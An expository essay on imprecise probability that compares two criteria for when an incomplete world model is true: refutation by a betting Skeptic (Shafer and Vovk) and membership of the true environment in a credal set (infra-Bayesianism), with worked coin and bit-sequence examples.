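# When is an incomplete world model true? Refutation by betting compared with membership in a set of probability distributions

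## What is an incomplete world model, and what could make one true?

An incomplete world model is a hypothesis that constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Mathematically, it is a set of probability distributions over observations, whereas an ordinary statistical hypothesis is a single distribution. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have long studied such sets under the name of imprecise probability. Two lines of research offer ways to judge these models, and their tests can give different results. In game-theoretic probability, developed by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, a player bets against the model, and the model is not refuted as long as the player does not grow rich. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, a model is true if the distribution that produces the observations belongs to the set.

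### The repeated-bit example

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives a small example in which the observations are an endless string of bits o₀, o₁, o₂, …. Every odd-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, so o₁ = o₀, o₃ = o₂, and so on. Nothing constrains the even-numbered bits, which might come from a fair coin, the binary digits of π, or an opponent trying to be unpredictable.

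A distribution μ over binary sequences assigns to each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the observations begin with x. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1), because the next bit must be 0 or 1. The conditional probability μ(1 | x) = μ(x1)/μ(x) is the probability that the next bit is 1 after the history x. We can also start with a next-bit probability for every history and compute μ(x) by multiplying the probabilities of the successive bits of x. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (de Cooman and De Bock, 2021) treats the two descriptions as essentially equivalent.

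So a single distribution contains a number for every next bit, including the bits that the pattern leaves open. Take the natural candidate, in which the even-numbered bits are fair coin tosses and the odd-numbered bits copy them. It gives the copying property probability 1, as it should. But it also gives a probability of about one in a million to the event that the first twenty even-numbered bits are all 0, and probability 1 to the event that half of the even-numbered bits are 1 in the long run. Neither commitment is part of the hypothesis, and any other choice of numbers brings commitments of its own. The hypothesis itself is the set of all distributions that respect the pattern:

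M = { μ : μ(o₂ₖ₊₁ = o₂ₖ) = 1 for every k }

A forecaster with a single distribution can still learn to predict the copies, even though no single distribution expresses the copying rule and nothing else. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, asked whether Solomonoff induction could do this. Solomonoff induction forecasts with one universal distribution in which strings with short programs are more probable. Its standard guarantee covers only computable environments, and the free bits in the example may follow no computable law. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that a normalised version of the method does learn the pattern: its probability for each copied bit tends to 1, whatever the free bits are. The unnormalised version, which reserves some probability for the string stopping, can fail. Solomonoff's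 distribution is incomputable, so this result doesn't help a learner that has to run on an actual machine.

### Why a learner smaller than its world needs such models

Much of learning theory starts from a class of complete hypotheses and assumes that one of them is the true environment, the law that produces the observations. This assumption is called realizability. For a Bayesian, it means that the prior gives the true hypothesis positive probability.

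Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) shows what can happen when the truth lies outside the forecaster's class of hypotheses. A forecaster assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the forecaster's probability for another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin in fact strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles near 1/2, which is crude but the best that any fixed bias can do. If the coin instead gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the forecast at the end of each long run is close to 2/3 for the side that just came up, right before the coin switches to the other side. The forecaster stays wrong for longer every time. On a string in which each fair random bit is followed by a copy of itself, the same forecaster would keep forecasting about 1/2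 and never learn that every second bit is certain.

An agent inside the world can't enlarge its class of hypotheses enough to solve this problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent with an exact model of its environment would need an exact model of itself, as big as the whole agent. Kosoy gave a computational version of the argument on the podcast AXRP (2021): a learner has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the learner does, and the learner therefore can't fit in its own hypothesis space. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, make the setting precise by treating the agent as an automaton that runs inside a universal computer, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. They draw a different conclusion,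 that the agent should keep adapting and never settle on a fixed solution.

Other learners also cause problems, even in a small world. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. If both players use such strategies outside H, each faces an opponent they had ruled out.

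One reader of Gelb's essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function on graphs returns either the size of the largest clique (a set of vertices that are all connected to each other) or the size of the largest independent set (a set with no connections at all). Both functions are NP-hard, so an efficient learner probably can't compute either one in general. But it can tell which function it has with a single query, because on a complete graph with n vertices the first returns n and the second returns 1. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a class that can be specified in practice, is feasible to learn, and contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right about the physical world, though it is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem.

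Researchers who give up realizability usually turn to agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and promise only that the learner will do about as well as the best member of some class. Kosoy notes that for forecasting these guarantees usually cover only the short term, and Kosoy and Pathak list many settings beyond supervised learning where they are unattainable. Incomplete models weaken realizability instead of dropping it. The environment can be arbitrarily complicated, provided that it satisfies one of the partial descriptions in the learner's class. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, 2020) gives the example of learning that every other bit is 0 when the full environment cannot be learned. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own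 movements and the objects around it fairly well, but for the people in the house it has only a set of possible distributions.

Several incomplete models can be true of the same environment. If fair coin tosses supply the free bits, the repeated-bit model is true, and so is the model in which every even-numbered bit is 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Credal sets and Knightian uncertainty

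The standard mathematical form for such a set is a credal set, which is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. A set is closed if it contains its limit points, and convex if, whenever it contains P and Q, it also contains every mixture λP + (1 − λ)Q with λ between 0 and 1.

Let p be the probability that a coin lands heads. The distributions with p in [0, 1/4] form a credal set, and so do those with p in [3/4, 1]. Their union is closed but not convex, since an equal mixture of p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 is p = 1/2, which lies in neither interval. Someone could produce this mixture by flipping a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to toss. A person who thinks both biased coins are possible, and has no view about which is likelier, has no grounds for ruling out this procedure.

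On a single toss, requiring the set to be convex also makes no difference to an agent that judges bets by their worst-case expected payoff. The expected payoff of a bet is linear in p, so its minimum over a set is the same as its minimum over the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. The hull of the two intervals is the whole of [0, 1], so taking the hull discards the knowledge that the coin is strongly biased one way or the other. Over many tosses, this loss can change the worst case, and then it matters when the mixing takes place.

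A credal set expresses Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which no single probability can capture. It differs from a probability held with low confidence. Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone might guess that blue has probability 1/3 and admit that the guess is shaky. That number still sets a fair price for a bet on blue, and the low confidence shows only in how readily the number changes when evidence arrives. With Knightian uncertainty, the probability of blue is the interval [0, 2/3]. In the interpretation that de Cooman and De Bock use, the lower end is the most one would pay for a ticket worth 1 if a marble drawn from the urn is blue, and the upper end is the least one would sell it for.

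The difference can show up in choices. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If red, blue and yellow have single probabilities r, b and y, the first preference requires r > b and the second requires b > r. Critics of this reading suggest that people just suspect that whoever offers the bet knows more than they do, which a single distribution can accommodate. Levi holds, in a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, that refusing to name a number may reflect a clear judgement that the evidence supports none.

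### Models of the next round and models of the whole history

Observations come in sequence, and there are two ways to put Knightian uncertainty into a sequence.

A round-by-round model gives a credal set for the next observation after each history. The actual distribution can be any member of that set, whichever members were used after other histories. One such model is "each bit is 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.6". A law μ satisfies it if μ(1 | x) lies in [0.4, 0.6] for every history x. The probability can be 0.5 throughout, switch from 0.4 to 0.6 after a thousand rounds, or be 0.6 after every 1 and 0.4 after every 0. The laws that satisfy the model form a convex set, because after any history the next-bit probability of a mixture is a weighted average of those of its components and so stays inside the interval. The repeated-bit model is also a round-by-round model, with the interval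 [0, 1] on even-numbered rounds and a single certain outcome on odd-numbered ones.

A whole-history model is a set of distributions over entire sequences, so it can impose constraints that link different rounds. An example is "the bits are independent with one fixed unknown bias". The bias can be anything from 0 to 1, but it must be the same in every round. The law that switches from 0.4 to 0.6 after a thousand rounds is therefore not in the set.

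This set isn't convex. In an equal mixture of the laws with bias 0.3 and 0.7, the first bit is 1 with probability 0.5, and the first two bits are both 1 with probability (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29. The chance of another 1 after a first 1 is therefore 0.29/0.5 = 0.58, so the bits are no longer independent. Independence and convexity also conflict more generally. Fabio Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* notes that the most direct definition of independence for credal sets violates convexity. For coin tosses, we can restore convexity by taking the convex hull of the fixed-bias laws. By de Finetti's theorem, this hull is the set of exchangeable laws, those under which reordering the bits of a string leaves its probability unchanged. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) uses this result.

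Ramdas and colleagues also warn against confusing two ways of mixing. If nature picks between bias 0.3 and bias 0.7 once, at the start, the long-run share of 1s is either 30% or 70%, never 50%. If nature picks again in every round, the result is a fair coin, with a long-run share of 50%. The model of the strongly biased coin from before therefore still rules out a long-run share of 50% if it is a whole-history model, with mixing only at the start, but rules out nothing if it is a round-by-round model with the interval [0, 1].

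### Two criteria

Under the membership criterion, a model is true when the true environment is in the set the model allows. The betting criterion uses a player called Skeptic, who starts with capital 1, bets at the model's odds and never goes into debt. The model stands as long as Skeptic's capital stays bounded or, in the finite form, stays below a threshold fixed in advance.

The membership criterion assumes that there is a true environment, a definite probability law that either belongs to the set or doesn't. One can hold a credal set without believing that such a law exists. The statistician Peter Walley distinguished cases where a correct probability exists but is unknown from cases where the probability is indeterminate. The betting criterion doesn't require a true environment and depends instead on the observations that occurred and the bets that Skeptic placed on them.

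A record can make a true model look false or a false model look true. Suppose the bits come from a fair coin, so that the 0.4-to-0.6 model is true by membership. A Skeptic who stakes everything on 1 in each round pays 0.6 for each ticket that returns 1 if the bit is 1, and after ten 1s in a row has multiplied the starting capital by about 165. Ten tosses of a fair coin all give 1 about once in a thousand attempts. Suppose instead that each odd-numbered bit copies its predecessor with probability 0.999999. The repeated-bit model is then false by membership, but Skeptic can profit from it only when a copy fails, and the chance of any failure in the first hundred bits is about 1 in 20,000.

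## When has a bettor refuted an incomplete model?

How much Skeptic's winnings count against a model depends on the rules of the betting game. In the first chapter of *Probability and Finance*, Shafer and Vovk (2001) trace the game to a 1939 book by the French mathematician Jean Ville, who worked with complete probability distributions. Shafer and Vovk extended the game to theories in which only some bets have prices.

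### The rules of the game

Take a round-by-round model, and call the player who decides the outcomes Reality. Skeptic's capital starts at K₀ = 1, and each round n has four steps:

1. The model supplies its credal set for the next observation, given the history so far.
2. Skeptic chooses a payoff S, which assigns a number S(o) ≥ 0 to each possible outcome o. One unit of the payoff costs 1, and Skeptic may buy it only if its expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the credal set.
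3. Reality chooses the outcome o.
4. Skeptic, who has put all available capital into the payoff, now has Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ × S(o).

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) states the game in this multiplicative form. Skeptic puts in all the capital but can keep any share of it safe by mixing a riskier payoff with the constant payoff S = 1, which returns the money. Since S is never negative, Skeptic never goes into debt.

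For the model "each bit is 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.6", a payoff S is allowed if p·S(1) + (1 − p)·S(0) ≤ 1 for every p in [0.4, 0.6]. The left side is linear in p, so only p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 need checking. Skeptic can buy a ticket worth 1 if the bit is 1 for 0.6, and a ticket worth 1 if the bit is 0 for the same price. Under a complete model with p = 0.5, each ticket would cost 0.5. Each distribution added to the credal set adds a condition on the payoff, so Skeptic gets worse odds under a less committed model.

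In the repeated-bit model, the credal set on even-numbered rounds contains every distribution, including the two that make one outcome certain, so S(0) and S(1) can each be at most 1 and Skeptic can't gain anything. On odd-numbered rounds the model gives probability 1 to a correct copy, so Skeptic can get an arbitrarily large payoff on a failed copy for free, and a single failed copy refutes the model outright. Shafer and Vovk designed their rules to allow the available bets to vary this much between rounds, from bets on every aspect of the next observation to none.

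No allowed payoff guarantees a profit. If S(o) were above 1 for every outcome, its expected value would be above 1 under every distribution, so the payoff would not be allowed. Reality can therefore always choose an outcome on which Skeptic makes no profit. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) includes this coherence requirement in a correspondence between Shafer and Vovk's games and Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability.

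The mathematical name for Skeptic's capital is a test supermartingale. This is a process M₀, M₁, M₂, … that is never negative, starts at 1, and satisfies

E_P[Mₙ | history up to round n − 1] ≤ Mₙ₋₁

for every distribution P in the model. Skeptic's capital satisfies the condition because each round multiplies it by a payoff with expected value at most 1. Conversely, any test supermartingale for a round-by-round model is the capital of some Skeptic, who buys the payoff Mₙ/Mₙ₋₁ in round n. T’Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes*, build a whole theory of expectation on this correspondence. For some whole-history models no allowed payoff can ever gain, and statisticians then use e-processes, which report the smallest capital from separate games against each member of the model.

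### Cournot's principle in betting form

The rules define what Skeptic may do but give no reason why a large capital should count against the model. Cournot's principle, the traditional link between probabilities and the world, is that an event with very small probability will not happen. If it does happen, that counts against the theory that gave it the small probability. Ville restated the principle in terms of betting. *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment* (Shafer, 2008) words his version as "You will not multiply the capital you risk by a large factor."

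For a single distribution, the two versions are equivalent. If an event has probability α, a ticket that pays 1 when it happens costs α, so a Skeptic who spends a starting capital of 1 on such tickets ends with 1/α if the event happens. Conversely, a bettor's final capital is nonnegative and has expected value at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches c with probability at most 1/c.

Ville's version also works when the model gives an event no single probability. Shafer's *Modernizing Cournot’s Principle* (2024) defines the upper probability of an event as the smallest starting capital that Skeptic can turn into at least 1 whenever the event happens. Under the interval model, the upper probability of ten 1s in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. This is the reciprocal of the 165-fold gain Skeptic makes by staking everything on 1 on every round.

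### The interval model against a coin with bias 0.7

Suppose the bits come from a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7, so the interval model is false by membership. Staking everything on 1 in each round is a poor way to find this out, because Skeptic loses all the capital at the first 0, and the chance of ten rounds without one is only about 3%. A more careful Skeptic spends a quarter of the capital on tickets for 1 in each round and keeps the rest. This multiplies the capital by 3/4 + (1/4)/0.6 = 7/6 after a 1 and by 3/4 after a 0.

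The expected value of this payoff is

(7/6)p + (3/4)(1 − p) = 3/4 + (5/12)p,

which rises with p. It is exactly 1 at p = 0.6 and about 0.917 at p = 0.4, so the bet is allowed. Under the true bias of 0.7 it is about 1.042.

Because the factors multiply, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factor:

0.7 × ln(7/6) + 0.3 × ln(3/4) ≈ 0.1079 − 0.0863 = 0.0216.

Log capital thus rises by about 0.0216 per round. For capital to reach 100, its log must rise by ln 100 ≈ 4.605, which takes about 213 rounds at this rate.

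Individual runs vary a lot. Replacing one 0 with a 1 multiplies the final capital by 14/9, and the number of 1s in 213 tosses has a standard deviation of about 7. In roughly three runs out of four, the capital after 213 rounds is between 4 and 2,100. On average, though, Skeptic takes between 213 and 221 rounds to reach 100. This follows from Wald's identity, by which the expected log capital at that point equals 0.0216 times the expected number of rounds, because the last bet can overshoot 100 by a factor of at most 7/6.

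No other allowed bet makes the bettor's capital grow faster against this coin. Its two factors, 0.7/0.6 and 0.3/0.4, are the ratios of the true probabilities to those of the member of the model closest to the truth. Ramdas and colleagues give the general result that when a bettor who believes Q bets against P, the likelihood ratio of Q to P maximises expected log capital. Any payoff allowed against the whole interval is also allowed against p = 0.6 alone, so none can do better than this bet.

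Skeptic chose these factors knowing the bias, but could instead estimate it while betting. One estimate, after n rounds with h ones, is q = (h + 1)/(n + 2), the forecast of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. If q is above 0.6, Skeptic uses the factors q/0.6 for a 1 and (1 − q)/0.4 for a 0. If q is below 0.4, the factors are q/0.4 and (1 − q)/0.6, and if q is inside the interval, Skeptic doesn't bet. All these bets are allowed, and since q approaches the true bias, the long-run growth rate is the same as if Skeptic had known it. But if the bias is 0.62, even a Skeptic who knows it increases the natural log of their capital by only about 0.00084 per round on average, and needs about 5,500 rounds to reach 100.

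### Ville's inequality: a true model is rarely refuted

If the coin's bias had been inside the interval, Skeptic could still have reached 100 by luck. Ville's inequality limits how often this happens. For any test supermartingale M, any member P of the model and any c > 1,

P(Mₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

The proof takes a few lines. Let T be the first round in which Skeptic's capital reaches c, with T infinite if it never does. Have Skeptic stop betting at that point and keep the money. Refusing to bet is always allowed, so the new capital, call it N₀, N₁, N₂, …, is still a test supermartingale. Its expected value under P starts at 1 and never rises, so E_P[Nₙ] ≤ 1 for every n. On every run where T ≤ n, the capital Nₙ is at least c, and on every other run it is at least 0. Therefore

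1 ≥ E_P[Nₙ] ≥ c × P(T ≤ n),

and P(T ≤ n) ≤ 1/c for every n. As n grows, P(T ≤ n) rises towards the probability that T is finite, so this probability is also at most 1/c.

The proof assumes only that P belongs to the model. The bound therefore holds for every member, so a model that contains the true environment is unlikely to be refuted by betting, even if nobody knows which member is the true one. This also holds when the environment reacts to Skeptic's bets. If an opponent watches Skeptic and changes the coin in response, but always keeps its bias between 0.4 and 0.6, the resulting law still satisfies the interval model. Skeptic's chance of ever reaching 100 is therefore still at most 1%.

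For some members of the set, the chance of a false refutation is much lower than the bound in Ville's inequality. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the gap. Skeptic's starting capital of 1 equals c times the probability of reaching c, plus three nonnegative terms: the expected overshoot beyond c, the expected losses from bets that are unfavourable under P, and the expected capital left on runs that never reach c. If the coin's bias is 0.6, the bet with factors 7/6 and 3/4 is exactly fair, so the second term is zero. With c = 100, the third term is also zero, because capital shrinks to nothing in the long run on runs that never reach 100. Only the overshoot remains. Since the capital on first reaching 100 is below 117, the chance of a false refutation is between 0.85% and 1%.

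With a fair coin, which is also in the model, the same bettor puts most of the starting capital into unfavourable bets and reaches 100 with probability below two in a million. This bound follows from Ville's inequality with the threshold 100²·⁹, because the capital raised to the power 2.9 is also a test supermartingale under a fair coin. So the error bound of 1/c is nearly tight when the true environment is at the edge of the set nearest to Skeptic's bets, and very conservative when it is in the middle.

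### A threshold or unbounded capital

Under the finite form of the betting criterion with a threshold of c = 100, a bettor has at most a 1% chance of ever refuting a true model, however long the game lasts. A higher threshold makes this error rarer but makes false models take longer to refute. In the coin example, raising c from 100 to 10,000 doubles the wait to about 426 rounds.

Under the infinite form, a true model is refuted with probability 0, because the chance of unbounded capital is at most 1/c for every c. In the coin example, the false model is refuted with probability 1, since by the law of large numbers log capital grows by an average of 0.0216 per round in the long run. But we generally can't tell after a finite number of rounds whether a model is refuted in this sense, because a bettor with a capital of a million after a thousand rounds may never win again. Shafer and Vovk consider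 the finite form more useful in practice and the infinite form better for clean theorems.

A Skeptic who can get unbounded capital can also get capital that tends to infinity. This matters because unbounded capital could keep reaching new highs and falling back almost to zero in between, which might seem too weak a standard for refutation. Shafer and Vovk (2001) show this in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers* by splitting Skeptic's starting capital into accounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every account follows the original strategy, but the kth stops betting once it has grown by a factor of at least 2ᵏ, when it holds at least 1. If the original capital is unbounded, every account eventually stops, so the total tends to infinity.

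The finite criterion also requires care about when to measure the bettor's capital. In an example from *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?* (Shafer 2025), a statistician tests whether a coin is fair by betting as if heads had probability 1/10. Each tail multiplies her capital by 9/5, and the first head cuts it to a fifth, after which she stops. If the first head comes on the tenth toss, she has about 198 after nine tails and ends with about 40. Had she fixed a threshold of 100, she would have stopped after the eighth tail with 110 and refuted the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Since she kept betting, her result is 40. *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer 2023) insists that a bettor can't claim a peak that later bets lost. The peak is still some evidence, since one divided by the highest capital so far can serve as a p-value, but Shafer argues that it is weaker evidence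 than an equal final capital would be.

### Why Skeptic must bet first

For any sequence of coin tosses, some betting strategy would have made a large profit. Against the interval model, a Skeptic who staked everything on the right bit in each of twenty rounds would have multiplied the capital by 5/3 every round, and so multiplied the starting capital by more than 27,000. If we could choose this strategy after seeing the record, we could use any record to refute any such model, so the betting criterion would be useless.

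Ville's inequality doesn't allow this, because it applies to one strategy at a time. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to stake everything on a string of twenty bits. Under any member of the model, each has only a small chance of success, but one of them is certain to succeed. The money lost on the others should also be counted. If Skeptic had divided the starting capital equally among all of them, the winning strategy would have multiplied about a millionth of that capital by 27,000, leaving Skeptic with less than 3% of the starting amount. Shafer (2023) gives the general rule that anyone who makes several separate bets against a forecaster has to report total winnings divided by total stakes.

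Cournot's original principle faces the same problem, known as the lottery paradox. Every ticket in a large lottery has a tiny chance of winning, yet one of them wins. Shafer (2024) quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". The usual reply is that someone must name the event before the experiment. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov’s Grundbegriffe*, finds this condition implicit in the version of the principle in Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 foundations of probability. Betting makes the condition harder to forget, because bets are placed before the outcome is known. Shafer adds that a prediction should rest on a simple betting strategy. An old French lottery drew five numbers from ninety in order, which gave more than five billion possible results, too many for anyone to make a separate prediction about each. This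 seems a good answer to the objection for testing, though what counts as "simple" remains a matter of judgement.

Skeptic doesn't have to write down a complete plan before the first round. A strategy can respond to the history, as the one that estimates the coin's bias does. Shafer (2023) also lets Skeptic improvise, choosing each bet using everything learned so far, including things outside the game, as long as the bet comes before its own outcome. Ville's inequality alone doesn't cover improvised bets, because its proof starts from a fixed rule that turns histories into bets. Shafer therefore treats the right to improvise as a principle we adopt rather than one a theorem could establish.

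The infinite criterion requires choosing the allowed strategies in advance, because for every infinite sequence, some strategy would refute the interval model. One can fix a single strategy, fix a list of strategies and give each a share of the starting capital, or restrict Skeptic to bets that a computer can calculate.

### How large a capital is enough

Shafer's recent statements of the principle have no fixed threshold. In the 2023 version, a bettor who starts with one unit and never risks more discredits the forecaster to the extent that the final capital is large. In the 2025 version, Shafer mentions that some statisticians conventionally treat a factor of 4 as serious evidence and a factor of 10 as strong evidence. He adds that a large factor may still be a lucky guess if the bettor had no good reason to consider the alternative behind the bets. Fixing a threshold in advance leaves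 less room for this judgement but gives a known error rate.

In a 2026 article for *ERCIM News*, Shafer ties Cournot's principle to the forecaster's past record. If a forecaster has withstood certain betting strategies, we may predict that it will withstand a similar one in the future. This form of induction is narrower than the old principle, which covered every event of small probability. Suppose the interval model has withstood a thousand rounds of bets on the overall share of 1s. On this view, we may expect it to withstand more bets of that kind, but we have no grounds yet to expect the same for bets on whether each bit copies the one before.

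A refutation also doesn't determine what should replace the model. Shafer and Vovk suggest that a theorist can respond by withdrawing some prices instead of adding more. After the coin with bias 0.7 refutes the interval [0.4, 0.6], the theorist could widen it to [0.4, 0.75]. A ticket on 1 then costs 0.75, and the payoff with factors 7/6 and 3/4 is no longer allowed, because its expected value at p = 0.75 is about 1.06. Since the theorist chose the wider interval after seeing the data, a fair test of it needs new rounds, with Skeptic's capital reset to 1.

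## What does it mean for an infra-Bayesian hypothesis to be true?

Under the membership criterion, the model [0.4, 0.6] is false for the coin with bias 0.7, even before Skeptic places any bets. Infra-Bayesianism applies this criterion to its simplest hypotheses, the crisp infradistributions, which are credal sets. Truth is a matter of degree for more general infradistributions, which arise when an agent updates on what it observes.

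### A credal set over observations

Consider an agent that only watches a sequence and earns a reward f, between 0 and 1, that depends on what it observes. A crisp hypothesis is then a credal set Ψ of distributions over whole sequences. It is true when the distribution μ* that produces the observations belongs to Ψ. The agent evaluates f by its worst-case expectation:

E_Ψ[f] = min { E_μ[f] : μ in Ψ }

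If the hypothesis is true, the agent's actual expected reward is at least E_Ψ[f], because E_Ψ[f] is the minimum over the distributions in Ψ and μ* is one of them. Conversely, if μ* is outside Ψ, some reward function has a lower expected value under μ* than under any distribution in Ψ, because Ψ is closed and convex. A crisp hypothesis is therefore true exactly when all its lower bounds on expected reward are correct. For example, if the reward is 1 when the next bit is 0 and 0 otherwise, the interval model gives a lower bound of 0.4, but the coin with bias 0.7 gives an expected reward of only 0.3.

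Kosoy uses these lower bounds to justify worst-case reasoning. The best case over a true set is only an upper bound, so it guarantees the agent nothing.

On AXRP episode 14 (2022), Kosoy explains that a Bayesian guarantee typically requires the environment to be absolutely continuous with respect to the prior, which means that every event with prior probability 0 also has true probability 0. Suppose a Bayesian is certain that the free bits in the repeated-bit example are fair coin tosses. If the free bits are all 0, an event with prior probability 0 has happened, and the guarantee no longer applies. The repeated-bit model contains every environment that fits the pattern, including this one, so its lower bounds still hold.

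### An agent that acts

When the agent's actions affect what it observes, a distribution over sequences isn't enough to describe the environment. Appel and Kosoy represent an environment θ as a rule that takes the history h and the agent's next action a and returns a distribution θ(h)(a) for the next observation. A model M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action. The environment is consistent with the model, written θ ⊨ M, if

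θ(h)(a) ∈ M(a) for every history h and every action a.

A model is true if the true environment is consistent with it.

Suppose that in each round an agent either presses a button or waits, and then sees whether a light comes on. In the model, pressing turns the light on with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and waiting never does. The model is consistent with an environment where every press works with probability 0.5, and with one where the probability is 0.6 for the first ten presses and 0.4 after that. But the model is false if the light would also come on by itself when the agent waits for a hundred rounds in a row, even if the agent never waits that long. Whether the model is true in this sense therefore depends partly on what would happen after actions the agent never takes, and the agent can't detect an error about those from its own record.

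The second of these environments shows that nature need not use the same distribution every time the agent takes a given action. Appel and Kosoy allow nature's choices to change over time and to react to the agent. In one of their examples, an AI system manages an investment portfolio while other traders study its past behaviour and try to profit from it. In another, a self-driving car meets new objects whose probabilities differ between days and places. A model can be true in both cases if its credal sets for the traders or the objects are wide enough, even if the agent doesn't know how the traders choose or how the objects' probabilities vary.

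Appel and Kosoy let a round be a whole episode, in which the "action" is the agent's policy for the episode and the "observation" is everything that happens during it. This lets the model express patterns across time even though the credal set M(a) doesn't depend on the history. The repeated-bit model fits this format if each round consists of two bits. Its credal set then contains every distribution that gives total probability 1 to the outcomes 00 and 11.

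### Crisp causal laws

Gelb uses a different format, the crisp causal law, which assigns each policy a credal set over infinite histories. To build one, we take a set of environments and, for each policy, collect the distributions it produces in them and the mixtures of those distributions. In Gelb's example, a particular observation follows the agent's first action with probability 1/12 in one environment and probability 1 in another, so the law allows any probability from 1/12 to 1. A natural definition is that a law is true if, for every policy, the policy's credal set contains the distribution that the true environment would produce.

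Every model of Appel and Kosoy's kind gives a crisp causal law, which we get by running each policy in all the environments consistent with the model. The model and the law are true of the same environments, apart from the technicality that the law ignores histories with probability zero under every policy. But many laws don't come from such a model. A law can be a whole-history model, such as "the button works with the same unknown probability in every round", whereas Appel and Kosoy's models let nature choose again in each round.

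A law can also be true of an environment outside the set used to build it. Suppose an agent gets one pull on one of two slot machines, and we build a law from two environments, one where both machines pay out and one where neither does. In reality, only the left machine pays out. Pulling left has the same result as in the first environment, and pulling right has the same result as in the second. Gelb's policies are deterministic, so these are the only two to check, and the law is true. The law doesn't preserve the fact that either both machines pay out or neither does, but the guarantee still holds because the agent follows only one policy and the law's lower bound is correct for each.

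### Many true models, one of them empty

If a model is true, so is any model with larger credal sets. If two models are true, so is the model formed by intersecting their credal sets, since θ(h)(a) lies in both. Each environment therefore has a smallest true model, whose credal set for each action is the closed convex hull of the distributions the environment uses for that action. If the button works with probability 0.5 throughout, the smallest true model gives exactly 0.5. If the probability is 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones, the smallest true model gives the whole interval [0.4, 0.6]. The agent can express this regular alternation only by treating two rounds as one.

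The largest model allows every distribution after every action. It is true of every environment, and Skeptic can't win anything against it, so it passes both criteria but gives no information about the world.

What distinguishes true models from each other is how much they guarantee. Suppose that the agent earns 1 if it presses the button and the light comes on, nothing if it presses and the light stays off, and 0.3 for waiting. If pressing really works with probability 0.5, then three of the true models have the following worst-case values:

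| Probability that pressing works, according to the model | Best action | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| anything from 0 to 1 | wait | 0.3 |
| between 0.4 and 0.6 | press | 0.4 |
| exactly 0.5 | press | 0.5 |

Appel and Kosoy define regret relative to the worst-case value of a true model. An agent with low regret on every model in its class will therefore achieve about the highest worst-case value of any true model in that class, or more.

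The empty model is always true, and waiting has the better worst case under it, but an infra-Bayesian agent may still press the button. This is because the agent usually has a prior over several models and averages their worst-case expectations. With weight w on the empty model and 1 − w on the interval model, pressing is worth 0.4(1 − w) and waiting is worth 0.3, so the agent presses as long as w is below 1/4. The empty model would have no effect on the choice if it gave both actions the same worst case, as it would if the agent earned nothing for waiting. The same averaging also applies to similar worries raised by readers of the original infra-Bayesian posts, for example that the agent would spend its time preparing for a meteor.

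The prior doesn't have to be true. If an agent gives equal weight to the biases 0.2 and 0.8 and the actual bias is 0.2, one of its hypotheses is true, but the mixture of the two is not.

### Why updating leads beyond credal sets

Suppose a machine prints 0, prints 1 or prints nothing, and the agent's credal set consists of two distributions, P and Q, and all their mixtures. Under P, the machine prints 0 with probability 3/4 and nothing with probability 1/4. Under Q, it prints 1 with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 3/4. The agent learns that the machine printed a digit, but not which one. It has half a dollar and can bet any part of it at even odds on either digit. Its reward is the money it ends up with.

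The obvious way to update, conditioning every distribution in the set on the news, can make an agent abandon the plan it would have chosen beforehand. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0 if the machine prints nothing. Betting x on 1 then has an expected reward of (3/4)(1/2 − x) under P and (1/4)(1/2 + x) under Q. The smaller of the two is largest at x = 1/4, so the best plan for a worst-case agent is to bet a quarter of a dollar on 1. But if the agent conditions every distribution once the machine prints something, P gives 0 for certain and Q gives 1 for certain. The probability of a 1 could then be anything, so the agent wouldn't bet.

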